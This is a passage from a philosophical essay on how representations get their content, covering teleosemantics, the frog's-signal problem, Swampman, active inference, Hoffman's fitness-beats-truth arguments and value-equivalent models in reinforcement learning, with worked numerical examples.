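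Ruth Millikan started from evolution and from the consumer of a representation. Honeybees that have found nectar return to the hive and dance, and the consumers are the other bees, which watch the dance and fly off. The direction of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and the length of its waggling phase to the distance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send the watchers 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights helped colonies survive when there was nectar at that place, so for Millikan the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, and it is false if a farmer has mown the flowers.

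On this view, a state can represent something even if it is usually wrong. Many prey animals run from any sudden noise, though there is usually no predator. The state that triggers running can still mean "predator", because the habit survived thanks to the times when there was one. This would be a poor design for a sense that served only to report accurately, but it suits an animal that loses a few seconds if it runs from the wind and its life if it ignores a fox.

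### What the frog's signal means

Teleosemantics has its own difficulty in determining what a representation's content is, and philosophers have debated it for decades using the example of the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana and their colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark moving objects. In philosophers' simplified version, each cell covers one location, and when it fires strongly enough, the frog's tongue shoots out to that place. The frog usually catches a fly, but it also snaps at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves on a wire.

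| Proposed content | Has the frog made a mistake when it snaps at a pellet? | Has it made a mistake when it snaps at a fly with no food value? |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | No | No |
| Fly | Yes | No |
| Food | Yes | Yes |

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's representation means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If all the small dark things that ancestral frogs swallowed were flies, selection for catching one was equally selection for catching the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them has the effect. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. This seems right, and it counts against "small dark moving thing" if the content has to explain the frog's survival.

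Karen Neander thought that the content of a frog's perception should help explain how the frog finds its prey. Biologists explain this by describing the features that the frog's eye can pick out, and nutritional value isn't one of them. She therefore preferred to say that the frog represents a "small dark moving thing", not food. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly and was unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

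Paul Pietroski's imaginary case gives her position some support. Creatures called kimus like the red colour of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. Their predators, the snorfs, hunt only in the valleys, so kimus with a taste for red survived. If content depends on what helped kimus survive, the state that sends a kimu uphill would mean something like "no snorfs this way", although no living kimu has ever met a snorf. Pietroski found this absurd. Shea accepts that meaning for creatures this simple, and suggests that readers resist it because they imagine the kimus consciously enjoying a sunset.

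Shea chooses "fly" over "food" because the frog has other mechanisms for catching other prey, and giving them all the content "food" would hide how they differ. He still can't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", so he settles on the deliberately vague "flyish". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* surveys more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem, including Shea's, and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

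Some of the remaining vagueness is harmless. English has more words for prey than a frog has ways of treating it, so there may be no fact about which word best translates the frog's signal. But whether the signal means "small dark moving thing" or "food" changes the role of the frog's needs. In the first case, they explain only why the frog detects that feature rather than another. In the second, they are part of the signal's meaning. Even then, a chemist could check whether the object would nourish a frog, so the signal's truth doesn't depend on what the frog does next.

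### States that describe and direct at once

A translation such as "food there" may also leave something out, because the frog's signal makes it strike. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference between directing and describing with a grocery list. The list is directive when a man uses it for shopping, so if he comes home without the eggs, the list is fine and he has to go back. The same list is descriptive when he uses it as an inventory of his bag, so if the bag has no eggs in it, he has to correct the list.

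Millikan proposed that some representations both describe a situation and direct action. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee dance describes where the nectar is and directs the other bees to go there, so no bee has to combine a belief about nectar with a desire for it. The frog's signal similarly indicates where a fly is and directs the frog to strike there. Gibson's affordances would suit this kind of representation well, since seeing that something is within reach already involves being partly ready to reach for it.

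Millikan thought that a purely descriptive state is useless to an animal unless the animal can combine it with a representation of a goal. A woman who knows there is a bakery on the corner can use this when she is hungry, when a stranger asks for directions, or when she wants to avoid the baker. The frog can use its representation of a fly in only one way. If Millikan is right, something close to a neutral picture comes late in evolution, and a creature acquires it by having many uses for the same information rather than none. This fits Marr's argument that accurate vision makes an animal flexible.

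Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that teleosemantics cannot keep this distinction. If its supporters add that simple representations both describe and direct, he says, their other principles imply that every representation must do so. The woman's knowledge of the bakery would then be the same kind of representation as the frog's signal, and Millikan's proposal would lose much of its purpose. One remedy is to set a stricter test for directive states. According to Ward (2026), such a state must help to bring about an outcome under varying conditions and be separable from any particular piece of behaviour. The frog's signal triggers one fixed movement, so by this test it would probably describe the fly without directing any action.

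### Learning as a source of content

Millikan's theory works best for signals that evolved, like the bee dance, but people learn most of what they represent. She held that a learned state gets its function from the mechanism that produced it. If evolution gave babies a mechanism for recognising individuals by their faces, the state a baby forms on seeing his father has the function of tracking his father. Shea thinks this fails for more general kinds of learning. Someone who learns to recognise the call of a loon, a water bird, uses a mechanism that picks up patterns of every sort. Nothing in that mechanism's evolution determines whether her new state is about loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound. Shea also doubts that brains contain identifiable consumers, because their circuits run forwards, backwards and sideways between regions.

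Shea therefore drops the consumer and allows more kinds of history to count. His theory begins with a task function, which is an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, from different starting points and in spite of disturbances. And something must explain why the system came to produce it or goes on doing so, in one of these ways:

- producing it helped the system's ancestors survive and reproduce;
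- feedback from producing it led the system to learn the behaviour;
- producing it helped this particular organism stay alive.

A designer's intentions can also supply a task function, but Shea sets this case aside because any content it gives a machine depends on what the designer already had in mind. Given a task function, the content of an internal state is the condition whose connection with that state most directly explains how the system performs its task. The connection may be a correlation or a match in structure, as when the relations among a rat's place cells match the distances between places.

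He illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a line and recharges at a fixed point. Suppose the charger is at the 10-metre mark. One internal register, r, varies with the robot's position, another, t, holds the target value, and the robot keeps moving until the difference between them,

δ = t − r

is zero. At 7 metres, δ is 10 − 7 = 3, so it moves on. At 10 metres, δ is 0, so it stops and recharges. Now suppose that a fault makes r equal 10 when the robot is only at 9 metres. Then δ is 0 too early, and the robot stops a metre short of its power supply. The register has misrepresented the robot's position, and this explains the failure, just as a correct value of r explains the robot's successes.

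Frances Egan has objected, as Shea reports in a reply to his critics, that the theory has an unrecognised pragmatic element and gives contents no explanatory role. An engineer could explain each movement of the robot from its circuits and wheels without mentioning the charger. Shea's book contains a fair answer. The robot reaches the charger from many starting points and after many kinds of interference. A list of the circuit's states in each case would be correct but would leave out that r tracks the robot's position in all of them.

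Shea's theory also allows states to have content even when they don't help an organism survive. A rat can learn to press a lever that directly stimulates the reward centres of its brain. This does nothing for its survival and may shorten its life, but on Shea's account the rat has a new task function, so the states that guide it to the lever can be correct or incorrect. Enactivists trace significance back to an organism's efforts to maintain itself, which Shea treats as one source of content among several.

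His condition about learning does not require a metabolism, so a machine that learns from feedback can in principle have content of its own, beyond what its makers had in mind. Landau and Keren draw this conclusion for language models, but also use the theory to question claims that neural networks converge on a single picture of reality. The theory does not imply that anything matters to such a machine. For example, a network that learned to sort parcels could misread a postcode without being any worse off.

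### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past, so they have the odd implication that a being with no history has no representations. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks out, greets Davidson's friends and discusses philosophy. *What really lives in the swamp?* sets out the argument that many philosophers have drawn from the story: Swampman answers questions thoughtfully, so he plainly has representations, but he has no history of selection, so teleosemantics must be false.

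Millikan replied that Swampman belongs to no species, so we can't assume that what we know about human beings applies to him. Shea finds this reply incomplete because some generalisations about human beings do apply to Swampman. He would fall off a cliff exactly as a human being would, for example. Shea thinks Millikan therefore has to explain why generalisations about content don't apply to him.

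His own reply is that, without a history, there is no success or failure for content to explain. He imagines two simple systems that lightning has just produced. Catcher reliably catches passing objects, while Misser reliably puts its hand slightly to one side, so that they glance off. If success is just whatever a system is disposed to do, Misser succeeds every time an object bounces away. If a random fault then turned Catcher into a second Misser, it would be succeeding at something else rather than failing. Nor could a guided missile consistently misrepresent its position and always land a kilometre north of its target, because landing there would count as its aim.

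Even a short history can supply the missing standard. Once Catcher has caught some objects and feedback has strengthened the habit, a fault that makes it miss counts as a failure. Shea accepts that a newly formed system of this kind represents nothing, but thinks it would soon begin to. He restricts the claim to simple systems and to processes below the level of conscious thought, and leaves open the possibility that Swampman has contentful thoughts from the start.

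This restriction removes most of the objection's force, because the story persuades people mainly through Swampman's conversation. It also means that Shea has not explained the thoughts that made the objection seem so strong. For machines, the objection is weaker than it first appears. When an engineer copies a trained network onto a new computer, the copy has never learned anything itself, but it has its present form because of what the original learned. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson only by accident.

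### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference tries to bring perception, action and survival under one formula. As Pezzulo and colleagues describe it, organisms continually reduce the errors in their predictions, either by updating their internal models to fit the world or by acting to bring the world closer to a desirable state. Both reduce a quantity called free energy:

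F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the organism senses, and s is the state of its surroundings, which it cannot sense directly. Its model, p, assigns probabilities to those states and to what it would sense in each of them. Its current guess, q(s), gives each possible state a probability, while p(s | o) is the guess it ought to make, given its model and what it senses. D measures how far the current guess is from that one, and is zero when they agree. The last term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and is larger when the model gives a lower probability to what the organism senses. The organism usually can't compute these two terms separately, but it can compute their sum using only its guess and its model, because the sum equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), weighted by q(s).

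A lizard is either in the sun or in the shade. Before it senses anything, its model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in the sun. The model also assigns a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm in the sun and 0.2 to feeling warm in the shade. The lizard then feels cool. Under the model, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so the surprise is −ln 0.17, or about 1.77.

| What the lizard does | Its guess that it is in the sun | D | Surprise | Free energy |
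|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cool and keeps its first guess | 90% | 0.32 | 1.77 | 2.09 |
| Feels cool and revises its guess | 53% | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Moves, feels warm and revises its guess | 98% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The lizard can lower its free energy only a little by revising its beliefs, because that can reduce D but not surprise. To lower it further, the lizard has to change what it senses, so it moves into the sun.

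The figure of 0.9 expresses the lizard's preference and need not reflect how much time it has spent in the sun. Friston reasons that a lizard can survive only if it spends most of its time within certain limits, so a surviving creature's model will treat conditions within those limits as likely. The lizard's need for warmth thus takes the form of a prediction that it will be warm, which it makes true by moving.

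### A picture of the world or a skill of staying viable

Jakob Hohwy, in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), reads such models as representations. He compares the brain to a scientist who has only indirect evidence and forms hypotheses about its causes. Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld reject the comparison in *The Anticipating Brain Is Not a Scientist* (2018). A good scientist gives up a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, but the lizard keeps expecting to be warm and changes the evidence. Bruineberg and his co-authors say such a brain would be a crooked scientist, with a stake in one result, the animal's survival.

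They think the theory fits better with enactivism and with Gibson. In their view, the whole animal, not just the brain, embodies the model, and free energy measures how badly the animal is attuned to its surroundings. A skilled animal reduces free energy by responding to the affordances that matter to it at the time, and it doesn't need to work out first what the world is like. They also argue that "inference" has too weak a meaning in Friston's theory to support Hohwy's comparison. For example, two pendulum clocks on the same beam gradually synchronize, and a mathematician could describe each clock as inferring the state of the other, though neither clock represents anything.

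This last argument counts against deriving representation from the formula alone, but it doesn't show that animals which fit the formula lack representations. Paweł Gładziejewski, in *Predictive Coding and Representationalism* (2016), argues that the models in these theories function as maps. They have four features that the clocks lack: their structure resembles the causal structure of the world, they guide action, the brain can use them when the things they model are absent, and it can detect their errors.

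Bruineberg and his co-authors have a stronger point, which is that the lizard's need for warmth biases its estimate of where it is. Suppose the lizard spends half its time in the sun. If its model gave the sun a probability of 0.5, the lizard would conclude on feeling cool that it had only an 11 per cent chance of being in the sun. Its preference raises this to 53 per cent. But this counts as a distortion only because the lizard is in fact either in the sun or out of it. A lizard that trusted the biased estimate and stayed where it was would get colder, and the mistaken estimate would explain why. By Shea's standard that is misrepresentation, which a mere skill of staying warm would not involve.

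Active inference does not require the bias either. In the version in Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston's textbook *Active Inference* (2022), an agent can have preferences about what it will sense in the future. It chooses between plans by scoring each on how much it is likely to reveal and how likely it is to lead to preferred sensations. The lizard can then estimate correctly that it is probably in the shade, and move because it prefers to feel warm. Its estimate works like Millikan's inventory and its preference like her shopping list, whereas in the earlier version a single number served as both.

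## Whether selection favours seeing what is useful or what is there

An animal might keep its estimate of how things are separate from its preferences, or its perceptions might mix the two. Marr assumed that accurate vision is an advantage. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman argues that natural selection generally drives accurate perceptions to extinction when they compete with equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness, an animal's success at surviving and reproducing.

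Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain his idea with an imaginary frog. It lays its eggs in pools, and the eggs hatch only if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose the frog can have only a few percepts, or perceptual states, in response to salinity. It would do better to have one percept for all the good pools and another for all the bad ones, whether too fresh or too salty, than to have separate percepts for low, medium and high salinity. It would then perceive how good a pool was for eggs rather than how salty it was.

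Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in different parts of the hard drive, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. He thinks all human perception may be like this, and even space and time may have little or no basis in the outside world.

The frog is an example of selective dependence. The claim about space and time goes much further, because it makes the objects that people perceive depend on perceivers. Hoffman and his colleagues support both claims with mathematical models of evolution.

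### Games with territories and payoffs

In 2010, Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman published simulations in which different ways of perceiving competed. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, describes a typical game. Two animals look at several territories, each with some quantity of a resource. The first takes the territory it judges best, and the second chooses from the rest. Each animal receives a payoff in fitness, and ways of perceiving that bring higher payoffs spread through the population.

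The payoff from a resource need not rise with its amount. An animal can die of thirst from too little water or drown in too much. Prakash and colleagues expect that payoffs will often peak at intermediate amounts, because bodies have to keep their internal conditions within limits.

Berke and colleagues use a small calculation to show why accurate perception loses such games. In their example, 11 quantities of a resource, from smallest to largest, have payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Suppose an animal sees every quantity as either red or green.

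| How the animal sees the quantities | Average payoff of red | Average payoff of green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 red, 6 to 11 green | 9.2 | 11 |
| 4 to 8 green, all others red | 4 | 17.6 |

The first animal's colours preserve the order of the quantities but are almost useless for choosing a territory. The second animal can just choose a territory that looks green. In the simulations by Hoffman's group, perceptions like the second animal's consistently took over and veridical ones died out.

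In these models, a perception is veridical if it preserves the structure of the part of the world it concerns, here the order of the quantities. The second animal fails this test because it sees very small and very large quantities as alike, but it makes no mistake about them. It sees green when the quantity is between 4 and 8, which anyone could check by measuring. Its colours leave out most of the order, much as Beck's Underground map leaves out the bends in the tunnels.

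### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash and colleagues moved from simulations to a proof. In their setting, each possible state w of the world has a probability and a fitness value f(w). The animal cannot observe w directly, but receives a sensory state x from a finite set X. Bayes' rule then gives P(w | x), the probability of world state w given sensory state x.

The theorem compares two strategies for choosing between options that produce different sensory states. Both use the same senses, probabilities and fitness values.

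- Truth works out the most probable world state for each sensory state, then chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- Fitness-only works out the average fitness to expect from each sensory state, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x), then chooses the option with the highest average.

In their example, an animal chooses between two foods, one of which produces the sensory state x₁ and the other x₂. There are three possible kinds of food.

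| Kind of food | Fitness | Probability given x₁ | Probability given x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| w₂ | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| w₃ | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

Truth treats x₁ as w₂, which is worth 4, and x₂ as w₃, which is worth 3, so it chooses x₁. This earns (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5 on average. Fitness-only chooses x₂, which earns (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6 on average, because x₂ is more likely than x₁ to be the very nutritious w₁.

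The theorem states that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of sensory states. In a very large population, a strategy that strictly dominates another drives it to extinction. The bound is 1/3 for four sensory states, 7/9 for ten and 97/99 for a hundred. It guarantees nothing for three or fewer, so it doesn't apply to the example with two.

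In the proof, Fitness-only always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, so Truth's top-ranked option can at best match that payoff. Prakash and colleagues then estimate the chance that both strategies rank the same option highest as 2/(|X| − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

Their estimate treats all pairings of favourites as equally likely. That is reasonable if fitness varies at random from one world state to the next. If similar states have similar fitness, the fitness of the most probable state is often a fair estimate of the average fitness, and the strategies should agree more often. Berke and colleagues point out that without some such regularity, an animal would gain nothing by perceiving a quantity.

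The larger problem is how the theorem defines "truth". The losing strategy acts as if its best guess were certain, but it has the same senses as the winner and perceives the world no more accurately. A walker who hears of a 40 per cent chance of a blizzard and leaves her coat at home because it will probably be fine is no more truthful than one who packs it.

The fitness-only strategy also depends on the truth, because if its probabilities were wrong, its averages would be wrong too, and an animal using it would choose badly. The theorem therefore shows that an animal should take account of everything it knows and how much is at stake, which is standard advice in decision theory, but not that an animal does better by knowing less.

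Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies probabilities about the world so that they could compare them on the same footing. They believe that real perception involves no inference about the objective world, and that its format need not correspond to the world's structure at all. But the theorem can't be evidence for this view, because the winning strategy does make inferences about the objective world.

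### Needs that change within a lifetime

In 2015 the psychologist Barton Anderson objected that Hoffman had considered only how animals adapt over generations, and not how they keep their bodies in balance from day to day. As Dalla Riva summarises the argument in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), an animal whose percepts track only payoff can tell that its salt level is wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low, so it can't tell whether to look for salt or fresh water. It needs percepts that rise and fall with the amount of salt, and a separate preference for a middling amount.

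A commentary on the theory, the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, makes a similar point about learning. Suppose the best quantity of a resource is 50 today and 75 tomorrow. An animal that perceives quantities can learn to prefer 75, but an animal tuned to today's payoffs may have the same percept for 25 and 75, since both are equally far from 50, and so be unable to learn to choose between them.

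Prakash and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds when payoffs change, because both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment. This is correct, but it assumes that both animals know the new fitness function and can recalculate. The fitness-only animal can recalculate only because it still has the probabilities of all the world states. An animal could not do this if its percepts had merged those states according to the old payoffs.

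Manolo Martínez published a family of counterexamples in 2019. These involve information that is useful only when an animal combines several signals, as Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues note in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026).

Suppose, for example, that the frog's body is short of salt half the time and has too much the other half. A salty pool is good for it in the first case and bad in the second, so the frog can't predict payoff from the taste of salt alone. A signal about the state of its body carries no information about the pool either. With both, the frog can work out whether the pool is good for it. Taste can't be tuned to payoff here because it has no connection with payoff by itself, so it has to track salt to be useful.

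Another critic, Hummel, objected that perception researchers do not hold the versions of veridical perception that Hoffman rejects. Hoffman's group answers in a reply to commentaries, the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that their simulations covered an exhaustive classification of possible definitions, and that none could compete with perceptions sufficiently tuned to fitness. That may be a good answer to Hummel, but it doesn't answer Anderson. A complete list of ways to perceive doesn't help if the games leave out changing needs and learning, which affect how much each way of perceiving is worth.

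### Many goals and one set of senses

Animals also have more than one need at a time. In 2012 Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh considered whether perception would become more veridical if it had to serve many goals. They saw "no principled reason why" it should, but left the question open pending detailed models. Berke and colleagues later built such models, using the framework of the earlier simulations.

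Their frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog tuned to egg-laying perceives very fresh and very salty pools as the same, so it can't find these larvae. A frog that picks out only the freshest pools eats well but lays its eggs in the wrong places.

The simulations used 11 resources in a fixed order and two percepts, red and green. Each run began with 1,000 agents that assigned a colour to each resource at random. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices. For each choice it saw between 2 and 11 resources, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff under the current payoff function, and took a resource of that colour. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs. Offspring inherited their parent's colour assignments, but each of the 11 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.

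Berke and colleagues varied the size of the set from which the simulation drew a payoff function for each choice. They left out functions that only rose or only fell, since these would trivially favour veridical perception. A strategy counted as veridical if all the red resources came before all the green ones, or the reverse. Only about 1 per cent of possible strategies meet this condition. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each set size.

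| Number of payoff functions | Runs in which a veridical strategy came to dominate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Most of the 8 per cent were accidents, in which the best resources happened to lie near one end. With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of agents in the final generation divided the resources as evenly as possible, into five of one colour and six of the other.

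Selection can favour veridical perception even when an animal has fewer goals. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two payoff functions and varied how much the two overlapped. When the functions were almost identical, 90 per cent of runs ended with a non-veridical strategy. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent of runs ended with a veridical one, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all runs did. So the variety of an animal's goals matters as well as their number.

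The results depend on the assumption that an agent cannot change how it sees things to suit its current goal. If a frog could see pools one way when it was ready to lay eggs and another way when it was hungry, evolution could tune each way of seeing to the payoff function for that goal. Hoffman's theory would then be compatible with any number of goals.

Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is not so flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments seemed to show that goals and burdens change what people see. In one, hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But the effect disappeared when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, so people had probably guessed what the experimenters expected. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the issue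 is still controversial and present their conclusion as conditional on how it is resolved.

They also accept that Hoffman may be right about animals with few goals, such as the dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung. An animal that perceives more dimensions than it has tasks could also devote one dimension to each task and tune it to that task's payoff.

Berke and colleagues conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", which is a much stronger claim than their results support. The veridical agents in their simulations can tell only whether a resource belongs to the lower or the upper half of the scale, which is the weakest possible way of preserving its order. The agents preserve order because neighbouring resources have similar payoffs under most of the functions, so giving neighbours the same colour is a good compromise. Berke and colleagues say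 they would expect no strategy to be favoured if payoffs jumped up and down along the scale.

### Which distinctions selection keeps

Dalla Riva provided a mathematical analysis, which the simulations lacked. In his model, the world has a finite number of states, and a fixed encoding assigns a percept to each. A task is a function that gives each state a payoff. The animal estimates the payoff from its percept, and the risk of an encoding is the squared error of the best possible estimates, averaged over all states and tasks.

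He proves that this risk depends only on which pairs of states share a percept:

R = ½ Σₓ (1/π(Cₓ)) Σ π(w₁) π(w₂) σ²(w₁, w₂)

Here Cₓ is the group of states that produce percept x, and π is the probability of a state or a group. The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of states in the group. The last term, σ²(w₁, w₂), is the squared difference between the two states' payoffs, averaged over the tasks. Every pair of states that an animal fails to tell apart adds to its risk, and adds more if the states are common and if their payoffs differ a lot across the animal's tasks.

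Suppose the frog's pools have four equally likely levels of salinity. From freshest to saltiest, the payoffs are (0, 1, 1, 0) for laying eggs and (1, 1, 0, 0) for feeding. A frog with one percept for levels 1 and 4 and another for levels 2 and 3 makes no errors about eggs, because the levels in each group have the same payoff. For feeding, each group contains one level worth 1 and one worth 0, so the frog's best estimate is always ½. That estimate is wrong by ½ every time, so the risk is ¼. The formula gives the same answer, since each of the two groups contributes ½ × 2 × (2 × ¼ × ¼ × 1) = ⅛, for a total of ¼.

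| Levels that share a percept | Risk for eggs | Risk for feeding | Average, if the tasks are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| {1, 2}, with 3 and 4 separate | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task needs only two percepts, but the two tasks need different pairs. Any two of the four levels differ in payoff on at least one task, so a frog must tell all four apart to do both tasks perfectly.

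If the frog can have only two percepts, the best grouping depends on how often it does each task. The first two groupings in the table are equally good if the tasks are equally common. If the frog feeds three times as often as it lays eggs, the first has a risk of 3/16 and the second only 1/16. Of these two, only the second respects the order of salinity, so Dalla Riva's result doesn't favour groupings simply for respecting that order.

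An agent can ignore some distinctions without doing any worse at its tasks. Suppose the mud at the bottom of a pool can be light or dark, and its colour affects neither the eggs nor the larvae. There are now eight states of the world, but a frog with four percepts can still have zero risk if it ignores the mud. Dalla Riva proves more generally that an encoding has zero risk if and only if it merges only states that have the same payoff on every task with nonzero probability. An agent trained on reward can likewise ignore whatever never affects its reward.

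He calls such an encoding ecologically veridical and relates it to von Uexküll's Umwelt. Adding a task can never reduce the number of distinctions an animal needs for zero risk, and may increase it. (Some researchers use a similar argument about many tasks to predict that neural networks will converge on one representation.) With a single task, the model gives Hoffman's result, in which nothing favours telling all the states apart. But the model doesn't penalise an animal with enough percepts for telling them all apart.

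Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues confirmed this last point by listing all 15 ways to group four equally likely states. One of their examples applies directly to the frog. A frog that distinguishes levels 1 and 2 from levels 3 and 4 always judges correctly whether a pool is good for feeding. A frog with three percepts, one for levels 1 and 3 together and one each for levels 2 and 4, has more information about salinity but judges correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

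The second frog does worse because it lacks the right distinction, not because it knows too much. On each of three tasks, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every grouping with every other grouping that kept all its distinctions and added more. The finer grouping did better in 90 cases, equally well in 45 and worse in none.

That changes if perceiving more information reduces the payoff. A frog that can't tell any pools apart will be right about feeding half the time, while one that recognises only the saltiest level will be right three quarters of the time. The second keeps about 0.81 bits of information about salinity. If each bit reduced the payoff by more than about 0.31 units, the first frog would be better off. Hoffman's claim concerns perceptions of equal complexity, and for these the results support his view that an animal should use its limited percepts for distinctions that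 matter to it.

Evolution may not preserve every useful distinction. Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 agents with 11 world states and up to 11 percepts. When the tasks clearly separated every pair of states, about 63 per cent of agents ended up telling all 11 apart. When some pairs had nearly the same payoffs, almost none did, because mutations merged those pairs faster than selection could remove the mergers. He also proved that a population can get stuck with the best encoding that mutation can reach, even if a better one exists.

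His use of "veridical" is also weaker than Hoffman's in one respect. An encoding counts as fully veridical if it gives every state its own percept, no matter which percept goes with which state. A frog could respond to four levels of salinity with four unordered percepts, and its risk would still be zero. Hoffman could accept this result and say it only requires an interface to have enough icons. There would have to be a further reason for the percepts to preserve the order of the levels as well, such as Anderson's point that an animal has to know in which direction to correct its salt level.

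### Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

Biologists learned about natural selection by studying fossils, finches and cells. If space, time and physical objects belong only to a human interface, then so does this evidence, and it is unclear why anyone should trust a theory based on it.

Hoffman answers that he relies only on an abstract principle, sometimes called universal Darwinism. Whatever makes copies of itself with variations, some of which do better than others, will evolve. The principle doesn't involve DNA or bodies in space. He adds that his argument is about perception and gives no reason to distrust logic or mathematics.

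This answer protects the theorem as mathematics, but not its application to human beings. The abstract principle doesn't settle how many goals people have, whether their goals change what they see, or whether payoffs usually peak in the middle, and the models give opposite results depending on such details. When Prakash and colleagues argue that payoffs often peak in the middle, they appeal to thirst, drowning, salt and oxygen, which people know about by perceiving them. They also point out that far more functions rise and fall than only rise, but that doesn't show which functions describe the lives of animals.

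Hoffman could instead use a reductio, assuming that perception is accurate and that evolution is true, then showing that these assumptions conflict. But the results on many tasks suggest that they do not. Creatures with varied goals and inflexible senses could evolve to perceive accurately the differences that matter to them, including those they need to do biology.

### A world the models take for granted

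All these models support selective dependence, and Dalla Riva's gives it an exact form: an animal's tasks determine which differences between states it needs to perceive. None of them supports constitutive dependence, because they all start with a set of world states that exists before any animal perceives it. Being good for eggs is a relation between a pool and a frog, as being food is a relation between sucrose and a bacterium, but the pool's salinity is not a relation of this kind. If it depended on the frog's percepts, nobody could say that the frog has the same percept for two different salinities, and there would be nothing to compare the frog's perceptions with.

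Hoffman could reply that the world states in his models stand for an unknown reality rather than anything as familiar as salt. In that case, the mathematics implies that the perceptions of creatures with many goals will preserve the differences in that reality that affect them. It doesn't establish whether distance and shape are among those differences, so it can't show that space is merely part of an interface.

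There is some reason to think that selection favours seeing space as it is. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) distinguishes tasks for which a cognitive shortcut is enough from tasks for which fitness requires truth, and puts visual perception in the second group. The fact that animals use spatial perception for many tasks supports this view. A frog needs to know how far away things are when it hunts, hides, jumps, looks for a mate or returns to its pool, and a way of seeing distance that suited only one of these activities would mislead it in the others.

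## What agents trained on reward need to represent

Some reinforcement learning agents plan with a learned model of the world. Engineers usually train such a model to predict what the environment will do next, whether or not it matters to the agent. Around 2020, several researchers argued that a model needs to get right only what affects reward, which suggests a representation tied closely to the agent's purposes. But theorems published since 2024 imply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environments work. The two sets of results are compatible because they concern agents with different ranges of goals.

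### Models that get the values right

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. A planner can calculate values step by step with a Bellman update:

T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here v is the current estimate of each state's value, a is the action that policy π takes in state s, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Repeating the update turns any starting estimate into the policy's true value function.

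Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T uses the environment's real rewards and transitions and T̃ uses the model's. Such a model gives a planner the right numbers for those policies and functions, whatever else it leaves out or gets wrong.

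Suppose a robot is in a room with two positions, by the window and by the door. The room's electronic wallpaper is either blue or yellow. At each step the robot stays or moves to the other position. When it moves, a motion sensor changes the wallpaper's colour with probability 0.6. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the window and 0 for each step it begins at the door, and the discount factor γ is ½. Its best policy is to go to the window and stay there. This is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 from the window and 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 from the door.

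The robot could have a model in which its position changes as it really does, but the wallpaper never changes colour. If the robot moves from the door, the update is still 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, because being at the window is worth 2 whatever the colour. The model is value-equivalent for every function that ignores colour.

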